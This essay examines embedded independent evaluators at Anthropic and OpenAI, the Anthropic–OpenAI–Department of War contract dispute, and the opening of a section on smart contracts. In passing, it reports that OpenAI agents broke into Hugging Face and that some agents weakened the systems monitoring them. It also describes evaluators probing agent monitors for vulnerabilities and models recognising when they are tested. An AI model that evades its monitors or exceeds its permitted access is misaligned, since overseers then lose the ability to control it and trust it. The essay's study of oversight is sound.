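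Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the idea great on 12 September and promised independent evaluators the same kind of access to his company's systems. OpenAI was under pressure at the time. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, and OpenAI disclosed its part only after Hugging Face had announced the breach.

That incident is also the best argument for putting evaluators inside a company. Outside testers used to receive a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive or work against their developers, gives three reasons why late testing is not enough. A dangerous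 model may cause harm while the company uses it internally. Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester cannot learn about by questioning the model. And models increasingly recognise that they are being tested. Apollo concludes that meaningful outside testing requires the same access as an employee has.

### What the agreements allow

Anthropic was the first to begin carrying out its pledge. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR, the nonprofit whose idea Anthropic's original scaling policy was based on, had started to receive employee-like access. Anthropic explained that it wants to account publicly for its decisions but cannot publish all the information behind them, because some would help malicious actors and some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive. An evaluator could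 see this information and give the public "evidence and reasoned conclusions". Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

The six METR staff have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions but has no veto over publication, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

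OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the terms of their agreements in some detail. Both agreements are much narrower than the one between METR and Anthropic.

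| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models and its handling of them | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks |
| Team and length | Six people; Amodei's pledge was for ongoing access | Six people for four months | Six weeks on site from early December; OpenAI approves the staff |
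| Access | Employee-like, including internal tools | Selected models, part-trained versions, training data and monitoring records; approved employees | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| What the company may keep out of the report | Narrow categories of sensitive information | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models |
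| What the evaluator may reveal about its limits | That Anthropic redacted material, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affect the conclusions, and any refusal by OpenAI to confirm what employees said | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how refusals and redactions affected the conclusions |

METR's work at OpenAI has two parts. In the first, METR will look for misbehaviour, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed, in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it. The second part, on which the two have only a preliminary agreement, would test the systems that monitor OpenAI's agents. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, have already spent three weeks probing the monitoring system as it stood in July, and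 they found vulnerabilities. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to an account of that exercise. OpenAI later reported patching the flaws that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

Goodfire is a doubtful case of outside oversight. It studies the internal workings of models, and its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to fix problems in training. It will publish some lessons as the work goes on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and notes a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but oversight requires outsiders to learn what a developer is doing, and here they learn it mostly as a by-product.

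OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's principles for outside assessors, published in September, included time to fix findings before they appear. Security researchers have long accepted such delays, because a report describing a flaw in a monitoring system helps attackers until somebody fixes it. However, the same delay could keep bad news about a model from coming out until after its launch. A fair rule would allow a delay only for a specific flaw and end it on a fixed date.

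If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it goes first to its contact at the company, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly, and the committee will receive the full, unredacted findings. This helps, because directors who have read a damning report cannot later claim they did not know. But the committee is part of the organisation being assessed, and the procedure includes no outside arbitrator.

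OpenAI's protocols for the pilots also provide for disclosure of conflicts of interest and for cooling-off periods, which usually stop people from moving straight from an evaluator to the company they evaluated. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks.

### How far OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's pledge

Transluce says its access is "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Apollo says its own access has "scoped rules". Apollo's pilot is a partial measure by the standard Apollo set in September.

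OpenAI's pilots restrict assessors' contact with employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". Evaluators who see only what they request can miss problems they don't know to ask about.

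Apollo can publish what it learns from these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or independent evidence supports it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week in August. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the records. If the records are missing or off limits, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. There is a decent reason for the rule, since engineers misremember things and a company should not have to answer for rumors. But the rule also makes it harder to report undocumented events, which Apollo can learn about only from insiders.

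The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend. Apollo's case for embedded evaluation began with the danger of models that companies use internally before release, or never release. Transluce will examine at least one such model, and OpenAI's board committee will learn specific details about it that the public won't.

OpenAI replies that nobody has yet established standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, though they have not finalised the details.

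Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the pilots, since nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but should also point out that they do not fulfil what Altman promised. OpenAI presented them as carrying out its commitments under the Accord, which he finds plausible, but did not mention the September pledge. The weaker, government-backed promise has therefore given OpenAI a way to claim compliance while leaving the stronger one unfulfilled, though that may change if the pilots grow.

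### What METR found at Anthropic

The most substantial product of embedded evaluation so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development. This matters because AI that greatly accelerates AI research could produce dangerous abilities faster than anyone can prepare for them.

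The project began on 12 August, two months before Anthropic announced employee-like access, and ended on 29 October. METR's staff, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and studied Anthropic's benchmark results, computing power, headcount and use of AI. They also saw staff surveys and forecasts for a future model. METR called the access unprecedented, but Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

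METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, a broader claim than METR's. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and the link to messier work is uncertain.

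The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. Scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from METR of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR added models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

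METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. On the simplest reading, if the pace of progress has doubled, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR did not find that AI could yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". It also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

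### The missing evidence and the right to mention it

Most of the evidence that METR found most informative is not in the public report. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, although its October announcement had described only narrow redactions. METR could freely publish its top-level conclusions, but not certain key intermediate measures, its estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential details that might help its rivals move faster.

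That reason has some merit, because a detailed account of how a company doubled its rate of progress would help others do the same, and a race to copy Anthropic is one of the outcomes that oversight should prevent. But a company that only wanted to protect a commercial lead would give the same reason, and outsiders cannot check which parts of the missing evidence it applies to.

The gap matters because a doubling of the normal rate of progress meets Anthropic's automated-research threshold. The public estimate is 1.9, with a confidence interval that extends well to either side of 2, so the published numbers don't show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Researchers at METR and Anthropic who had seen the redacted evidence were also very unsure how to interpret it. The companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judged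 that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low but that they had plausibly crossed the threshold. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the November report and thought Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then.

To guard against misleading redactions, METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. Suppose an evaluator has six alarming pieces of evidence and four reassuring ones, and the company redacts the six. Without a right to disclose the redaction, the evaluator would publish an alarming conclusion alongside only reassuring evidence, and readers would attribute the conclusion to the evaluator's temperament. If the evaluator could report that most of its best evidence was missing,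 readers would know that the published evidence was a poor guide to the whole, and they could ask the company why it had removed the rest.

METR used this right by putting the notice at the top of the report and including a table of what it could and could not discuss. Apollo negotiated similar terms with OpenAI. It calls them "meta-transparency" rights and considers them essential to its pilot. Each of its two planned reports will list the questions it could not assess.

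The right has limits. In METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the evaluators had to judge which redactions were relevant enough to their conclusions to need a public notice. They acknowledged that this was subjective and that some interesting supporting details were redacted without a notice. An evaluator that wants to stay on good terms with a company might lean towards calling a redaction minor.

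More fundamentally, the notice cannot replace the evidence. Other researchers can't repeat METR's analysis, and METR concedes that the public must rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Cryptographic proofs can let an auditor check narrow facts, such as which model produced an answer, without trusting the developer. They would not help much here, because METR had to weigh interviews and ambiguous forecasts, which two careful people could read differently.

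### How independent are the evaluators?

Gyges published his attack on the Anthropic arrangement in September, a month before the terms came out. He argued that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has.

Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people he was auditing would normally have to step aside, and Gyges doubts that many of METR's staff would meet that standard. One member of the November assessment team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

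METR's funding is less of a worry because METR relies on donations and took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, though it did receive free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. METR has a published policy on conflicts of interest and promises to disclose any that it cannot remove. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no shares in the company they evaluate.

METR's published work is stronger evidence of its independence than any of these policies. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic Risk Report on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere. It published the critical review alongside a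 second version covering the corrections it expected Anthropic to make.

The second complaint, about size, has held up better. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks did about 28 person-weeks of work, on a question about which Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain. Apollo's six people at OpenAI will do nearly four times as much if they all work full time for four months. A small team has to let the company's staff guide it through unfamiliar systems and may miss whatever they leave out, though more staff would not help if the company withheld the evidence. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, has made the related point that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

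The third complaint is the most serious. Midway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. METR reported this but couldn't insist on finishing the check. Anthropic faced no penalty, and the public still doesn't know the split.

OpenAI's terms give it the same power. Transluce can ask for more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce would struggle to sue over a refusal, because the agreement leaves that decision to OpenAI. Even if OpenAI broke a clear term, a court would have trouble valuing the harm to an unpaid evaluator, and the public, which has more at stake, is not a party to the agreement. OpenAI, by contrast, could show commercial damage if an evaluator published its secrets. The contracts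 are therefore easier to enforce against the evaluators than against the developers.

An evaluator can still withdraw and explain why. Threatening to do so puts some pressure on a company that has advertised the arrangement, but an evaluator that follows through loses its access. METR noted in November that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, and it admitted in the Frontier Risk Report that its need for good relations had shaped the process. For example, it had offered participating companies what it called a "silent exit option".

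### The dismissals at OpenAI

Developers also have power over the people who talk to evaluators. Two days after Brockman signed the Accord, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been a point of contact for an independent evaluator investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Koch and two co-authors, who share a background in frontier labs and support for whistleblowers, see the dismissals as proof that the companies cannot police themselves.

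OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They dispute this and say they do not believe they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Mikita Balesni recalls being told that OpenAI had lost trust in a researcher who spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Jasmine Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and reported it within minutes. The cases may not all have the same cause, and outsiders cannot establish whether any of the three broke a legitimate rule.

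The dismissals could still affect an evaluation, because an engineer who knows about them has a good reason to tell an assessor as little as possible. OpenAI's November rules might help, because an employee on the approved list knows they are allowed to talk to the assessor. But OpenAI draws up that list, and an employee with something awkward to report may not be on it.

### What a bank examiner has

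Both Amodei's essay and Anthropic's October announcement compare embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison is accurate about desks and building passes, but bank examiners also have powers that METR lacks.

An examiner of an American national bank may by law examine all the bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Corruptly obstructing the examination is a crime. If the bank's conduct is unsafe, the examiner's agency can order it to stop, fine it, or remove its executives. The bank cannot end an awkward line of inquiry halfway through or decide which employees the examiner may meet. The law also requires a senior examiner who has been responsible for a bank to wait a year before taking a job there.

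In the deterrence model from the first section, an evaluator who raises the chance of detection from 20% to 90% cuts the penalty needed to deter a breach worth $100 million to the developer from $500 million to about $111 million. But the Accord provides for no penalty, so apart from whatever state or European law applies, the developer risks only its reputation and standing with investors.

That risk can still be considerable. According to NPR, METR's November report prompted calls for new regulation of AI that builds more powerful AI. Five days after the report appeared, Anthropic told investors in its amended share prospectus that it had reached its automated-research threshold. It is unclear whether METR's work hastened that disclosure, but Anthropic would have found it awkward to tell investors much less than METR had just published.

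METR does more for the public than a bank examiner in that it can publish its findings, while bank examination reports are confidential. Having legal powers also doesn't guarantee that supervisors will use them. The Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse in 2023 found that supervisors had identified some of the bank's weaknesses but failed to act forcefully enough. A good arrangement for AI would give evaluators a bank examiner's right of access and let them publish what they find.

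Congress could take a first step without creating a new agency. The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that it subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz, who accepts that some redactions were necessary to get the report, agrees that legislators should ask for the full version. A committee could read the redacted evidence in private, keeping it from Anthropic's rivals, and the company could not refuse simply because the evidence was commercially sensitive.

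## Contract terms or technical safeguards: Anthropic, OpenAI and the US Department of War

The earlier cases concern outsiders trying to bind an AI developer. In early 2026, two developers tried to bind a customer, the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wanted the military to use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or to run weapons without human control. Anthropic relied on contract terms, while OpenAI accepted looser terms and relied more on its own software and staff. Because the firms' aims were so similar, the two methods can be compared unusually directly, although both contracts remain largely confidential.

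### What Anthropic wanted in its contract

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had Claude Gov, a version built for national security work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had dropped many of its usual restrictions, so the military could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. Anthropic still banned its use for "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

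These bans were "purely contractual". Anthropic could not see the Department's prompts, and it could not alter a model or shut it down after delivery. Claude Gov included software that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the software could not block anything. Anthropic would probably have learned of a breach by the Department only if somebody told it.

In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to replace the restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. A promise to obey the law would therefore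 have allowed much of the surveillance that worried him. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he considered current models too unreliable, and he accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence.

According to the broadcaster DW, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's bans on these uses would have barely restricted the Department, but it objected to letting a supplier set them. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Anthropic that his other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the Department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, later said Anthropic's leaders had told him that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception.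 But the district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its usage policy.

By the end, the two sides were arguing over a few words. Mowshowitz explains in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that the Department offered to maintain human oversight and the ability to override or disable the system "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers thought this wording would let the Department decide that oversight was not appropriate. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the Department's proposed compromise included "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". Mowshowitz, who relied partly on private sources, reports that the Department eventually offered to drop most uses of "as appropriate", but insisted on being able to analyse large amounts of third-party and public data about Americans.

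On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on the 26th. OpenAI, which had started negotiating only on the 25th, signed its own agreement on the 27th.

### OpenAI's clauses

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The company also published some of the contract's wording, which is narrower than the red lines.

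The main clause lets the Department use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes". In practice, the Department's own lawyers are the first to decide what is lawful, often in secret. Glover (2026), in *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, quotes Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, as saying that "every bad intelligence scandal in the last 30 years had a legal memo" claiming compliance with the same legal authorities.

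Under the weapons clause, the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. If no rule requires human control, the clause forbids nothing, and the Department writes its own policy. The contract also cites the Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which requires rigorous testing but does not ban such weapons.

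For intelligence work, the original text ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, pointed out that such wording is not a complete prohibition. A surveillance programme with a few internal limits could be described as constrained. The published text also did not mention data bought from commercial brokers, which was Amodei's main example.

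OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen its limits. This matters because a president can revise an executive order and the Department can rewrite its own directives. But the published text gives a version date only for the weapons directive, while the clause on human control refers to "Department policy". Mowshowitz reports that almost all the legal opinions he had seen rejected OpenAI's reading, though he thought it was arguable for the dated directive.

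After a public backlash, OpenAI and the Department amended the contract on 2 March. Under the new terms, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S ...". The Department "understands" this to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including with commercially acquired personal data. The Department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

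The amendment was a substantial improvement. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army whom Mowshowitz quotes, noted that it restricts the use of purchased data more than current law does. The Department also seems to have conceded to OpenAI the point that, by Mowshowitz's account, it had refused to concede to Anthropic a few days earlier.

Carson then imagined how an "evil" general counsel might get round the new wording. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which the clause names, gives "surveillance" a technical meaning centred on intercepting communications, so a lawyer could argue that searching purchased location records is not surveillance. "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest something that continues over time, so a single query about who visited a mosque in Tulsa and booked a trip to New York might be neither. Carson was unsure whether the government would argue this,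 and thought the language an improvement if both sides acted in good faith, but a binding term also has to hold when one side acts in bad faith.

### What OpenAI's safeguards could catch

OpenAI has responded to such criticism by saying that the clauses are only one of several protections. Katrina Mulligan, who leads its national security partnerships, wrote that "technical controls are often more reliable than contract clauses". She said the Department was content to let OpenAI build its models however it liked and refuse any request, as long as the company did not try to govern operations through a usage policy.

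OpenAI deploys its models to the Department only through the cloud, with what it calls a safety stack, meaning the protective software and trained behaviour around a model. The stack includes classifiers that screen requests and answers. Security-cleared OpenAI engineers help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are also involved.

| Safeguard | What it could detect or stop | What it could miss |
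|---|---|---|
| Cloud-only deployment | Running the model on a drone or other device beyond OpenAI's reach | Work done in the cloud that guides a weapon elsewhere; surveillance, which needs the cloud anyway |
| Refusals trained into the model | Requests with an openly forbidden purpose | The same work split into innocent-looking steps |
| Classifiers | Suspicious patterns, such as repeated requests for files on named people | The legal authority for a search, the origin of the data, or whether a person will review the result |
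| Cleared staff | Misuse they come across while helping users, including context that software lacks | Operations the Department does not show them |

OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on the device. Glover cites an unnamed source who told The Verge that much of the "kill chain", such as identifying and tracking a target, runs on large models in the cloud. A weapon with a data link could then act on the results. Keeping the model off devices prevents the serious misuse of running it in a drone that operates without a connection, but does little to stop the model from choosing the drone's target beforehand.

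More fundamentally, the classifiers cannot determine whether a use is lawful. If an analyst asks the model to match phone locations with travel bookings, a classifier can detect this kind of request, but not whether a court has issued a warrant, whether the phones belong to Americans, or how the Department obtained the records. The legality of the search may depend on all three, and even lawyers with the whole file can disagree about it. OpenAI would have to use a cruder rule, such as blocking every bulk search of location data, which would also stop lawful searches.

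Even a good classifier would produce many false alarms. If 100 out of a million requests were part of a forbidden surveillance programme, a classifier that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag 90 forbidden requests and 9,999 legitimate ones. If OpenAI blocked every flagged request, it would block about 111 legitimate military requests for each forbidden one. If its security-cleared staff reviewed the flagged requests first, they would need time and access to the legal background.

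It is also unclear whether OpenAI may block a lawful request. Mowshowitz describes a belief that under an "all lawful use" clause, a developer could not deliberately design its safeguards to refuse lawful and otherwise safe requests. He does not say this belief is correct, and OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its safety stack. But the published clauses do not mention the safety stack or require the Department to accept a refusal. The March amendment gives OpenAI a much stronger case for blocking the uses it expressly forbids.

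Safeguards can also fail because of the AI systems they are meant to control. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its own AI agents had weakened the systems monitoring them.

### Are OpenAI's red lines more enforceable?

OpenAI claims that its red lines are "more enforceable" than those in earlier agreements, including Anthropic's. This is true of detecting violations, because OpenAI's software can examine requests as they arrive, whereas Anthropic depended on what other people told it.

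When Anthropic did ask about a military use of Claude, the question was held against it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei told the Department that Anthropic had no objection to the use, but Michael still wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Software monitoring would at least let a developer learn about such uses without having to ask.

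However, OpenAI uses its better monitoring to enforce weaker rules. Anthropic wanted to ban mass surveillance even where it was legal, while OpenAI's original contract text largely deferred to the law. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". That seems too harsh if the layer can block requests, since Anthropic had no comparable way to enforce its usage policy. But outsiders can't tell how often the layer has blocked requests, or what the Department did afterward.

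The remedy is also weak. OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if the government broke it, "as with any contract". Termination would not undo a surveillance programme or a strike. The Department could move to another vendor, and OpenAI might find it hard to explain its decision publicly, because the evidence would probably be classified. Standard US procurement contracts require a contractor to keep working while a dispute is pending. OpenAI has not said whether its agreement contains such a term.

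In the deterrence model from the first section, OpenAI's software raises the probability of detecting a breach, but the only penalty for the customer is the cost of switching suppliers. Anthropic's treatment suggests that a developer that withdraws may suffer more than the customer that broke the terms.

A better agreement would combine Anthropic's explicit bans with OpenAI's ability to see and refuse requests. The software could then enforce a list of forbidden uses without having to assess what the law allows. OpenAI's March amendment partly does this, though a determined lawyer could still interpret its wording in many ways.

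### The designation and two conflicting rulings

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. The Department formally designated the company in early March under two laws that define such a risk differently. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue and challenged them in two courts.

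Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The law at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She held that the law is aimed at covert acts, and that openly insisting on contract terms does not make a company an adversary. By then, the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. It also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

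Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The record made the government's alarm hard to believe, because the day after the Department formally designated Anthropic a risk, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin's ruling left the Department free to choose another supplier.

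The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, considered the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it declined to suspend the designation, although it thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one, holding in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Department considered essential, not for advocating AI regulation.

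The rulings conflict on the government's motive, but much of the difference between them comes from the statutes. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its function. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. Anthropic therefore won against one designation but remained excluded under the other.

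On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Krumins and Ligon's (2026) case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

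### When control over a model becomes a risk

The appeals majority treated Anthropic's influence over Claude as a risk in itself. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into the model had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The incident that the government's lawyers repeatedly cited in California involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem.

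Anthropic told the court that it had no back door or remote kill switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber", meaning that the military will need the next version even if Anthropic cannot change the one it has today. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

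This argument has some merit, because an army that depends on a model gives leverage to whoever trains it, much as Hart's power plant depended on the coal mine. But every developer trains its own models, so on this reasoning the Department could designate almost any of them. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

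Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, interpreted "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". She concluded that the law covers deliberate subversion and deception, not a contractor openly enforcing limits the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

OpenAI is more vulnerable to the majority's argument than Anthropic was. It runs its safeguards in the cloud, can update them, and says it can refuse requests while the military is using the system. This is close to the power that Michael wrongly attributed to Anthropic. OpenAI has avoided the same treatment as Anthropic by accepting the "all lawful purposes" clause, but if its relationship with the Department worsened, the Department could cite these safeguards as evidence of a risk. OpenAI therefore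 has a reason to avoid using its strongest safeguards in doubtful cases, where they would matter most.

Customers elsewhere share this worry about technology they do not control. Chinese customers, for example, suspect that American chips may contain controls. One response is to let the customer check what the supplier has changed. The Department and outside cloud providers already test each new Claude model before the military uses it, though tests may miss behaviour that a developer has hidden.

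The two sides could also share control. They might agree on a list of forbidden uses and require signatures from both to change the classifiers that enforce it. A commander could have an emergency override that works immediately but sends a record to an inspector outside both organisations. This would let the commander act without first calling the supplier, while sparing the supplier from having to rely on the Department's word about what happened.

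## Contracts that execute themselves: The DAO and Parity

Anthropic and the Department of War disputed who could set the rules for a model the military relied on. Smart contracts are meant to avoid such disputes by putting the rules where neither side can change them. A smart contract is a program on a shared digital ledger that holds money and pays it out when its conditions are met, without needing a court to enforce the terms.

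The cryptographer Nick Szabo coined the term "smart contract" in the 1990s. His model was the vending machine, which completes a sale by itself and should cost more to break open than the coins inside are worth. Szabo wanted to build contracts into other kinds of property. If a driver stopped paying off a car loan, a program could transfer control of the car's electronic keys to the bank, which might be cheaper than sending someone to repossess it. He recognised that the program would need exceptions, such as not disabling a car while it was travelling at 75 miles per hour on the freeway.

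Smart contracts are meant to address several worries about ordinary contracts, according to Grimmelmann (2019) in *All smart contracts are ambiguous*. People may interpret a contract differently, a judge may take a bribe, and the loser of a lawsuit may hide his assets. A vending machine avoids most of these problems, but its owner can still tamper with it. Enthusiasts therefore put their programs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers copy and check. On Ethereum, a blockchain with its own currency, ether, each participating computer runs the same programs and confirms the results. Anyone who wants to falsify the ledger has to win over a large share of the participants.

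### The DAO

The DAO, launched in 2016, was a venture capital fund run by a program on Ethereum instead of managers. Its investors voted on what to fund. Under its written terms, the code took precedence, and no other document could "modify or add any additional obligations or guarantees" beyond it.

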